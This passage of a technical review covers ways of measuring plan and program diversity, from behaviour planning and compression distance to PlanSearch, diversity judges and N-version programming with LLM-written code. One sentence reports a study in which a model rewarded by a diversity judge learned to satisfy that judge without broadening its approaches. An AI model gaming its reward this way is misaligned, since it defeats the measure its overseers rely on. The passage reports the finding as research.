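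A more direct approach is to let users say which differences they care about. A criteria-based distance gives each plan a value for every criterion, and the distance between two plans can simply be the share of criteria on which their values differ. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this approach because someone has to supply the criteria for every new subject.

In *Behaviour Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024) place plans in a grid whose dimensions are the user's criteria, and call each box a behaviour. The behaviour count of a set of plans is the number of boxes its plans occupy. Their planner finds a plan, forbids its behaviour and searches again, so each new plan falls into a new box.

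In one example, planetary rovers collect samples, and plans are compared by the number of rovers used and the order of the samples. Of two sets of three plans, the first has higher action-based (0.81 against 0.55) and state-based (0.47 against 0.29) scores, but it contains only two behaviours, while the second contains three. A grid of the two criteria also shows why two plans count as different, which a single distance cannot do.

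To test whether the behaviour count measures diversity, the researchers applied it to the output of two existing planners, one designed to produce diverse plans and one designed only to list the best plans. The first planner's output had higher counts in every setting, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The counts therefore match what the planners' designers intended, but this is a modest test.

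They then compared their own planner with the existing diverse planner, asking each for five plans of the shortest possible length. On the 131 tasks that both solved, their planner produced an average of 4.3 behaviours per task, compared with 2.5 for the existing planner when its plans were selected by action distance. But the existing planner solved far more tasks, 404 against 213. The comparison is also partly circular, because only their planner was searching for different behaviours, which is what the comparison counted. Roberts and colleagues had already warned against using the same metric to guide a search and to evaluate it.

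How useful a grid is for finding backup plans depends on its criteria. If the hospital chose the method of copying and the final system, the four plans would fall into three boxes, with A and B together. Adding the method of detecting corrupted records would reveal a weakness that A, B and D share, because all three rely on "matching totals", but the hospital would have to suspect that weakness before it could choose the criterion.

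### Compression distance

The normalised compression distance needs neither criteria nor a model of the problem. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, describe it as a practical approximation to a theoretical distance based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given text. No algorithm can calculate that length for every text, so the practical version uses an ordinary file compressor:

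NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose two plans each compress to 60 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 66 bytes, the second plan adds little new, and the distance is 6/60 = 0.1. If it compresses to 120 bytes, the compressor detected no overlap, and the distance is 60/60 = 1.

Goldman and Kuter (2015) brought the measure into planning in *Measuring Plan Diversity*. They object that earlier distances lack a theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results on the same plans. A well-behaved distance should be zero only for identical plans, and the distance between two plans should never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The action distance breaks the first rule because it is zero for any two plans that have the same actions in a different order.

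The version that divides by combined length breaks the second rule too. If one plan contains only action a, another only action b, and a third contains both, the first two are at a distance of 1. Each is 1/3 from the third plan, so the distance through the third plan is 2/3, which is shorter than the direct distance.

Goldman and Kuter compared the compression distance with earlier measures and found strengths and weaknesses in each. They also used it to choose varied training examples for a system that learns to break tasks into smaller ones. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the main problem with the compression distance is that differences in naming and notation affect the score, because a compressor works on the characters in a plan and not on what they refer to. The measure can also be used on plans in ordinary prose, and researchers have applied it to text from language models,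 but the naming problem is likely to be worse in prose. As with the word counts, the distance between hospital plans A and C would probably be smaller than the distance between A and B.

The standard formula also compares only two texts at a time. Cohen and Vitányi's *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications* extends it to larger collections, which could in principle provide one score for a plan set.

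### Why planners' failures are missing from the evidence

None of these studies executed plans under a range of conditions and recorded which ones failed together. When they evaluated something other than search effort or how metrics compared, it was usually user preference. In *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, Nguyen, Do, Gerevini and colleagues (2012) offer people a varied set of plans in the hope that at least one suits them. A set can meet that goal even if a single event, such as a storm, would make all its plans fail.

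The definition of a plan helps to explain the omission. A formal plan must reach its goal if its actions have the effects the model describes, so its failure vector is empty unless someone assumes the model is wrong.

The action distance would predict joint failure if exactly one action were impossible, every action were equally likely to be the impossible one, and each plan needed all of its actions. Under these assumptions, two plans P and Q both fail only if they share the impossible action. If at least one fails, the probability that both fail is |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|, which is one minus the action distance. For the two truck plans, this is 6/24, or 25%.

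Useless actions break the assumption because a plan can succeed without them. Common causes of failure also break it. For example, a closed road makes several actions impossible in both truck plans, even though the actions have different names. The hospital's misread dates are another common cause.

Researchers could test such cases by rerunning every plan in a simulator under changed conditions. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) extends diverse planning to problems that have a simulator but no formal model, with crisis management as one example. It reports that little work exists on diversity in this setting. The paper aims to generate different plans, but the same simulators could produce failure vectors.

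Work in 2026 has moved towards practical uses. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of behaviour planning in storytelling, urban planning and game evaluation. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) comes closer to a test against reality. The paper's program generates scenarios, which are possible futures an organisation might prepare for, and counts two scenarios as different if they end with different values on factors an analyst has chosen.

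*Polyscene* generated scenarios of up to five events, starting from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Across these scenarios, 5 of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each was the final event of a scenario. Five pairs picked at random would include all three of the pairs that went to war only about 2% of the time. However, the model was published after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced its rules. In a second case study, on the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

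This checks whether a set of futures covers what later happened. It does not involve plans that fail. But such scenarios could serve as the conditions in a table like the hospital's, if somebody worked out how each candidate plan would fare in each one.

### From prose to a formal plan

Language models usually write plans in prose, and most of these distances need more structure than prose provides.

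| Distance | What someone must extract |
|---|---|
| Actions | The steps, under standard names, with the people and objects involved |
| States | The starting situation and the effects of every step |
| Causal links | What each step needs and which earlier step supplies it |
| Landmarks | The goal and all the available actions, including those that no plan uses |
| User-chosen criteria | Each plan's value on every criterion |
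| Compression | Nothing, but wording then affects the score |

The first difficulty is that the action distance needs standard names. Without them, it counts hospital plans A and B as different plans. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) matches the steps of model-written plans to those of formal plans by comparing the meanings of action names and of the objects involved. This matching is uncertain in the same way as semantic measures of whole plans, but at the level of single steps. Asking a language model whether two steps express the same idea has a similar weakness.

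The same paper simulates each model-written plan only as far as its last executable action. In one example, the first action is to pick up a block that is not on the table, so the simulation never leaves the initial state. A state distance then has almost nothing to compare. Simulation of a prose plan can also stop early simply because the author left out an obvious step. Hospital plan D leaves out the step where staff start to use the new system, so anyone who formalises the plan has to add it.

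The choice of goal can matter even more. Plan C counts as a plan only if the goal is for staff to have correct and usable records. If the hospital instead defines the goal as having staff on the new system, the formal comparison excludes plan C, the candidate least likely to fail together with A.

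## Counting distinct ideas in plans for code

Translating a prose plan into a formal one is laborious, but programming problems offer another way to study plans. A model writes a plan in ordinary language and turns it into a program, and tests show whether the program works. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* to test whether more varied plans lead to more solved problems. They suspected that a model asked for many programs mostly returns slight variations on the same wrong one.

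### From plans to tested programs

Their measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. If each problem counts as one test condition, pass@k is one minus the all-fail rate of a set of k programs. When attempts at a problem succeed independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers generate n programs, count the c that pass, and calculate:

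pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n all fail. With two correct programs out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, PlanSearch, works in five steps:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several observations about it, typically three to six, such as a suggestion to use binary search.
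2. The system forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one.
3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the system again forms every combination of at most two.
4. For each of the resulting combinations, the model writes a solution in ordinary language. The system then tells the model that this solution is wrong, whether or not it is, and asks for another.
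5. The model turns each solution into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then into Python.

Four observations at each stage would give 11 × 11 = 121 combinations and 242 programs. Actual runs usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, but they are meant to lead the model to ideas it would not otherwise try. Wang and colleagues compared PlanSearch with repeated sampling, which asks the model for a program many times.

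### Programs written from the same sketch

They also tested whether the idea behind a program matters more than how the model implements it. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote five sketches, which are short solutions in ordinary language, and then 25 programs from each sketch. After excluding problems that the model always or never solved, they had 75 problems and 375 sketches.

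When Wang and colleagues grouped the programs by sketch, the success rates moved towards 0% or 100%. If the choice of sketch made no difference, then on a problem the model solves 40% of the time, about ten of the 25 programs from every sketch would pass. The programs in a group differ in their code but share an idea, so the shift is evidence that the decision, more than its wording, determines whether a program passes.

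Leaving out the easiest and hardest problems makes the contrast look sharper, because it removes the problems whose own success rates were 0% or 100%. But it does not explain why sketches for the same problem led to such different results. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since 25 programs with a true success rate of 40% would rarely have fewer than 5 passes or more than 15.

In a related experiment, a model described passing programs in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote new programs from the descriptions. Even descriptions of about ten tokens (words or parts of words), which can hold little beyond the main idea, significantly raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate.

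Suppose, as an idealised case, that two of a problem's five sketches always lead to a working program and the other three never do. Two programs from the same randomly chosen sketch both fail 60% of the time, and writing more programs from that sketch doesn't lower the chance that they all fail. Two programs from different sketches both fail 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4), which is less than the 36% expected if their failures were independent.

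Open-ended plans are unlikely to divide so neatly into those that work and those that fail. A programming problem has fixed tests, and a program built on the wrong algorithm will usually fail them even if the model writes it well. Hospital plan A works in seven conditions out of ten, and careless staff could make it fail in any of those seven.

### Idea diversity and the gain from more attempts

To measure the variety of ideas, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare programs for the same problem in pairs. It received the problem, both programs and a summary of the idea behind each, and answered yes or no to whether the ideas were the same. If S is 1 for a similar pair and 0 for any other pair, the score for n programs is:

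D = 1 − (sum of S over all pairs) / C(n, 2)

D is therefore the probability that two programs picked at random are dissimilar. Wang and colleagues describe it as the probability that the two are similar, but their formula and worked examples give the opposite.

D depends on how evenly the programs are spread over the ideas. If 40 programs are split equally between two ideas, D is 0.51. If 39 share one idea and the other has a different one, D is 0.05. If a judge saw that A and B of the four hospital plans are the same plan and considered the others different, one of the six pairs would be similar and D would be 0.83. Plans A and D, taken alone, would score 1, the maximum, even though they share two of their three failures.

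Across models and methods, a higher D went with a larger relative gain (the increase from pass@1 to pass@200, divided by pass@1). Wang and colleagues describe the correlation on LiveCodeBench as strong and found a similar pattern on two easier benchmarks. The table gives results for five models from 2024. Its last two columns are for repeated sampling and were calculated from the published scores.

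| Model and benchmark | pass@1 | pass@200, repeated sampling | pass@200, PlanSearch | Relative gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% | 0.37 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, LiveCodeBench | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% | 0.29 | 1.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LiveCodeBench | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% | 0.38 | 1.48 |
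| o1-mini, LiveCodeBench | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval+ | 81.6% | 88.9% | 98.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 |

PlanSearch's results are good evidence that varying the plans helps. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, it cut the all-fail rate from 44.4% to 23.0%. It also lowered that model's pass@1, so better individual programs cannot explain the gain. PlanSearch used nearly six times as many tokens per program as repeated sampling, but still did better once the budget reached about 10,000 tokens per problem.

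The correlation between D and the relative gain is weaker evidence. Pass@200 cannot exceed 1, so the relative gain cannot exceed (1 − p)/p, where p is pass@1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's relative gain could be at most 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 0.23 on HumanEval+, however varied its ideas. Weaker models have more room for a relative gain, so differences in capability may explain part of the correlation.

This limit explains little of the difference between the first four models in the table, which have almost the same pass@1. It matters more for o1-mini and for comparisons between methods, because Wang and colleagues calculated each method's gain relative to its own pass@1. Suppose two methods both reach 77% with 200 attempts, but one has a pass@1 of 44% and the other 35%. Their relative gains are 0.75 and 1.2, although the second method solves no more problems with 200 attempts and its single attempts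 succeed less often.

The results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, depend heavily on the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues found that its ideas were not very diverse and considered its gain consistent with their claim. But o1-mini benefited most from repetition when measured by the ratio of its all-fail rate to its single-attempt failure rate. A single attempt failed 30.5% of the time, while all 200 attempts failed on 9.2% of problems, a ratio of 30%. For the other four models on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was between 67% and 80%.

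Both measures depend on how a model's successes are spread over the problems, as well as on diversity. In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, one model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. If attempts are independent, allowing 20 attempts instead of one raises the first model's score from 53% to 67% and the second's from 13% to 84%. The second model gains far more, although the example doesn't assume that its ideas are more varied.

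Pass@k also assumes a perfect evaluator. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes pass@k values as upper bounds and notes that current selectors cannot achieve much of the possible improvement. Programming problems often come with a few public tests, which make selection easier. PlanSearch discarded programs that failed these tests and reached 77.1% on LiveCodeBench with 20 submissions instead of 200.

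### Holding quality constant

A fairer test of diversity compares sets whose members are equally likely to succeed. Lee and colleagues ran such a test on 469 math problems, each with at least three approaches that had led a model to the right answer. A model wrote several solutions with each approach, and the researchers assembled equal-sized sets of solutions that covered different numbers of approaches. They drew the approaches at random, so the expected quality of a single solution did not depend on how many approaches a set covered.

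Sets with more approaches had a higher pass@k for all three models tested. They also did better when the system chose a single answer by majority vote or with a learned score. The increase in pass@k follows from arithmetic whenever approaches differ in how often they succeed, as in the idealised case with five sketches. The experiment shows that the effect is large enough to observe even among approaches that had already worked at least once. In a separate test, training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives.

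*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a system closer to the proposer-executor arrangement. A planner writes four outlines together, and an executor develops each into a full solution. The aim is for the attempts to succeed on different problems. Four independent attempts that each succeed with probability 0.25 solve a problem 68% of the time. If their successes never overlapped, the probability would be 4 × 0.25, or 100%.

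On problems from three years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using outlines from a small planner instead of repeated sampling raised pass@64 from 53.3% to 57.8%. The success rate of a single attempt barely changed, from 25.4% to 25.2%. Sets with more distinct outlines, as judged by another model, tended to have a higher pass@4, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59. The correlation for finished solutions was 0.32. Executors followed their outlines about 70% of the time and sometimes switched strategy when the first one failed, so varied outlines do not guarantee varied execution.

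Wu and colleagues then trained the planner to maximise pass@k directly. Pass@64 rose to 62.2% and the correct solutions became more varied, but the overall variety of solutions did not increase further. Counting distinct ideas therefore does not measure whether some ideas succeed where others fail.

### Who decides whether two ideas differ

Each of these studies relies on a model to decide which ideas are distinct. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) examined how six recent models judged 100 pairs of programs. The models largely agreed on which pairs were more alike, but they disagreed on how different two programs must be to count as distinct algorithms. This is a problem for D, which depends on a yes-or-no answer for every pair.

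Jangra and Muresan scored whole sets of programs with the Vendi score, using embeddings trained to match model judgements. On 1,000 problems, 50 solutions from the most diverse of 24 models averaged 4.84. Human solutions scored 14.27, though there were typically only about half as many. Pooling solutions from all 24 models increased diversity less than prompting one model well, because the models tended to choose the same popular approach. Using models from several developers may therefore add fewer new ideas than people expect. However, the human solutions were all correct, so this comparison doesn't show how diverse failures are.

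A judge can work well for evaluation but poorly as a training target. The main judge in the mathematics experiments disagreed with only two of the 64 labels on which the human annotators were unanimous. But when Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for approaches that a different judge counted as distinct, the model learned to satisfy that judge without broadening its approaches. Diversity fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the main judge, which was not used in training.

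What counts as a different idea also depends on the task. Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight categories, each with its own definition of functional diversity. Responses to a factual question with one correct answer should not differ. Solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in strategy, stories in plot or setting, and advice in viewpoint. The category closest to open-ended plans covers design problems with many partly verifiable solutions, such as designing a room for comfort and low energy use.

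To validate the framework, 11 people labelled 105 pairs of responses as the same or different without seeing these definitions, and another 11 labelled them with the definitions. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90. The table compares several measures with the first group's votes.

| Measure | All tasks | Design problems |
|---|---|---|
| Three model judges given the definitions | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
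| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The judges did better than the general measures, but there were only 15 pairs of design responses, so changing a single label could shift those correlations noticeably. The study left out problems with one verifiable solution, the category most like the programming problems in PlanSearch, because the annotators lacked the mathematical background.

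The definitions are also useful for generating responses. Explicitly asking for different strategies for a mathematics problem produced two or three strategies among five responses, whereas asking for a "different" answer did not produce different strategies.

### Comparing the causes of failure

Even a perfect judge of strategies would count hospital plans A and D as different. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Vendi score to the causes of failures instead of to the solutions. The paper studies methods in which a model reviews its failed attempts and writes better instructions for future ones. For each failed attempt, another model diagnosed the cause in one general sentence, without task-specific details. The researchers then embedded these sentences and calculated the effective number of distinct causes.

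The new instructions helped less when the causes were more varied, with a correlation of −0.5 across datasets, models and methods. The association remained after adjusting for initial performance, dataset, model and method. One likely reason is that a single set of instructions can correct one recurring mistake more easily than many unrelated ones.

Comparing diagnoses could reveal weaknesses in a set of plans that comparing strategies misses. If diagnoses of the same cause are treated as identical and diagnoses of different causes as having nothing in common, the Vendi score of the six diagnoses is 3.0 for hospital plans A and B, 3.8 for A and D, and 4.8 for A and C. A higher score means the causes are more varied, and the pairs with higher scores have lower joint failure rates.

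The scores match closely only because each condition in the example has a single cause of failure. Two plans can fail in the same condition for different reasons. During a power cut, one plan might lose half-copied records while another leaves staff unable to log in. The diagnoses would differ, but neither plan would work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues pooled failures from many tasks, so their score does not measure whether several candidates for one task fail together. Varied causes made useful instructions harder to write in their setting, but they are an advantage in a plan set if they arise under different conditions. The only way to establish this is to record where each plan fails.

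## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

In the 1980s, software engineers began recording which inputs make programs fail, to test a method called N-version programming. In this method, several teams write programs to the same specification without communicating. The programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method works best if the programs fail independently, and its early supporters expected separately written programs to do so.

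### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test that expectation. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work but let them choose their own methods and reference books.

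Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number of such shared failures expected by chance, if the programs failed independently, at 127. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

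Some pairs overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and on 613 others. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or about 0.3 inputs.

Some of these overlaps came from a shared misconception. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs. It made another fail on only 37 of those, because the rest of its algorithm was different.

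### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and that the testing had been inadequate. They also cited their own experiment, in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance but only one pair of faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the number of identical faults was the wrong measure. In their own experiment, programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the code. These faults were linked by the calculation that the input required. They added that their critics published no test of independence, and that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and variables,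 which left the programs less room to differ.

The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a NASA experiment with 20 programs. It used a development method close to the one their critics recommended, and its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently. But the critics were probably right that method matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues later showed that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can greatly reduce the number of shared failures.

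Voting can greatly reduce failures even when programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs individually and 0.004% when they voted in groups of three. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why separate work does not produce separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how uneven difficulty across inputs makes programs fail together, even when their programmers have no contact. They consider the population of all programs that people might write for a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of that population that fails on x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty function, because a high value means most programmers get that input wrong.

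Developing two programs independently then means drawing two at random from the population. The probability that both fail follows in three steps:

1. For a fixed input x, the two draws do not affect each other, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)².
2. The input is also random. Averaging over all inputs gives a joint failure rate of E[θ²], where E stands for the average.
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so the joint failure rate can be written as follows:

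P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, since each program fails with probability E[θ]. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. The average pair therefore fails together more often than it would under independence whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.01 for 90% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 10%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail at a rate of 0.059², or 0.0035. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, about seven times higher. When one program fails, the input has an 85% chance of being difficult, which raises the probability that the second program also fails from 5.9% to 42.5%.

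Higher accuracy does not restore independence, because the excess depends on the variance of θ, not its average. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, programs fail on only two inputs in 10,000. If they failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assume, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. Adding programs can also make the vote less reliable on inputs where θ is above 0.5. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails there 65% of the time.

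These results are averages over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may, by chance, fail on entirely different inputs.

### Two processes with different difficulties

The picture improves if the two programs come from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the theory to two development processes, for example teams that must use different programming languages or testing methods. Each process has its own difficulty function, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

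P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are difficult for one process tend to be easy for the other. Suppose process A has the difficulty function from the last example, and process B has the same one, except that a different 10% of inputs are difficult. Each program still fails 5.9% of the time. The joint failure rate falls to 0.0011, less than a third of the rate under independence.

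Littlewood and Miller also describe a development process as a sequence of decisions, and show that different decisions make different failure behaviour likely. This gives some theoretical support for comparing plans by their decisions instead of their wording. But it doesn't show which decisions matter, and Littlewood and colleagues note that developers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods well enough to choose a complementary pair. A second process can also be so unreliable that two programs from the first process would be better than one from each, however differently the two processes fail.

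The same formula applies to two finished programs, or two plans, if their failure vectors replace the difficulty functions. The covariance is then the joint failure rate minus the product of the individual rates. For the invented hospital plans, the covariance is 0.21 for A and B, 0.11 for A and D, 0.01 for A and C, and −0.09 for C and D.

### Language models take the programmers' place

A language model can write hundreds of programs to one specification at little cost, so researchers have recently returned to these experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents, which are systems that let a language model write, run and correct programs. They obtained 69 attempts using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of these passed the 200-test screening.

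Twenty-seven of the 48 programs did not fail on any of the million inputs. But 429 inputs made at least two programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. About three quarters of the expected overlaps involve a single weak program with 10,469 failures, so the comparison understates how much the other programs' failures overlapped. Within each language, 419 inputs made two or more programs fail, compared with an expected 3 to 24.

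Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 had identical failure vectors.

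Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, probably because two programs with the circle mistake outvoted the third.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared both the text and the failures of programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. Their text measure, CodeBLEU, combines shared word sequences with similarities in a program's structure and in how data moves through it. For each pair, they also compared the number of shared failures with the number expected under independence. They calculated the expected number as for the Virginia and Irvine programs above, a method that allows for differences in accuracy.

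Programs from the same model had very similar text and tended to fail on the same tests, more so than programs from different models. But even programs from different models failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

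### The reliability improvement ratio

Almeida and colleagues connected these experiments to the theory of difficulty. They generated programs with 14 models in C, C++, Java and Pascal, at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 where the model allowed it. For comparison, they used thousands of programs that people had submitted to a programming contest site before language models were common. There were three problems:

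- 3n+1: find the longest sequence that a simple rule produces from any starting number in a range.
- Factovisors: decide whether n! (the product of the whole numbers up to n) is divisible by m.
- Factors and Factorials: count how often each prime number occurs in the factors of N!.

They assumed a system that fails only if both of its programs fail, and measured the benefit of the second program with the reliability improvement ratio:

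R = average failure rate of one program / average joint failure rate of a pair

A ratio R of 1 means that the second program adds nothing. For two independent programs that each fail with probability p, R is p/p², or 1/p. In the worked example above, R is 0.059/0.0251, or 2.4, compared with 17 if the programs failed independently. To control for capability, Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable programs step by step and compared pools with the same average failure rate.

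| Problem and languages | Average failure rate | R, two human programs | R, two model programs | R under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, all languages | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, all languages | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials, all languages | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |
| 3n+1, C++ with Java | 1 in 20,000 | 193 | 44,378 | 20,000 |
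| Factovisors, C++ with Java | 1 in 10,000 | 817 | 349 | 10,000 |

Programs written by models did much better than human programs on 3n+1, but worse in the other three rows. Pairing a human program with a model's program usually gave the best results. In the first two rows it raised R to 6,342 and 407, more than either source achieved alone. For some pools of 3n+1 programs, these mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. The C++ and Java pairs written by models also did better than independence on that problem.

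### Why the largest ratios are fragile

At very low failure rates, R can depend on one or two programs. If only one program in a pool of n ever fails, two random draws can both fail only by picking that program twice, so R equals n whatever the fault is. Several published ratios fit this pattern closely. For Factors and Factorials, 1,205 model programs passed every test and R was 1,206, while 2,091 human programs passed every test and R was 2,093. For programs in C alone, R was 384 with 383 perfect model programs and 897 with 896 perfect human programs. The higher human R on this problem therefore probably reflects a larger pool of perfect programs rather than more varied failures.

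R is fragile for another reason when pairs are drawn from two separate pools. If the few flawed programs in one pool share almost no failures with those in the other, the joint failure rate is close to zero and R becomes very large. On 3n+1, pairing human programs with those of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, gave a ratio of over 2.9 million at an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability comes from the human program. On Factovisors at the same failure rate, pairing human programs with those of commercial models gave a much higher ratio (1,251) than pairing them with those of open-weight models (167).

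This fragility also weakens the evidence on programming languages. Almeida and colleagues conclude that models construct their solutions differently in different languages and so avoid shared failures. The ratio of 44,378 supports this, but Ron and colleagues found identical failure vectors across languages, and Nogueira and colleagues found only a small effect of language in their experiment. Both findings count against it as a general rule. A proposer told to write its plan in a different format may well keep the same assumptions.

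### Temperature

Raising the temperature produced fewer usable programs but more varied failures. On Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. Over that range, R for two model programs generated at the same temperature rose to a peak of 4.73. R peaked at 3.51 on 3n+1 and stayed near 1.15 on Factors and Factorials. The comparison did not hold accuracy constant, so part of the rise may come from a change in how often the programs failed.

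When the partner was a human program, R stayed about the same at every temperature: 2.3 on 3n+1, 8.2 on Factors and Factorials and 15.2 on Factovisors. Almeida and colleagues see this as evidence of a fixed gap between the failures of models and people. A simpler explanation is that R mostly reflects how often human programs fail on the tests that model programs fail. On 3n+1, about 43% of human programs failed on each of the difficult tests, and 1/0.43 is about 2.3.

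### What a failure vector can reveal

Programs written by people had trouble with 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for 3n+1, while only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models failed on them. Each test gives the two ends of a range, the first between 1 and 100 and the second between 1 and 50. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 possible combinations. The failures almost certainly come from assuming that the smaller number comes first.

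Two programs can share this assumption and have little else in common. The only sign of it in the source text is the lack of a line that swaps the numbers, and a measure of textual distance gives that line no more weight than any other. The assumption shows up immediately in a failure vector, and a reader who knew to look for it would also spot it.

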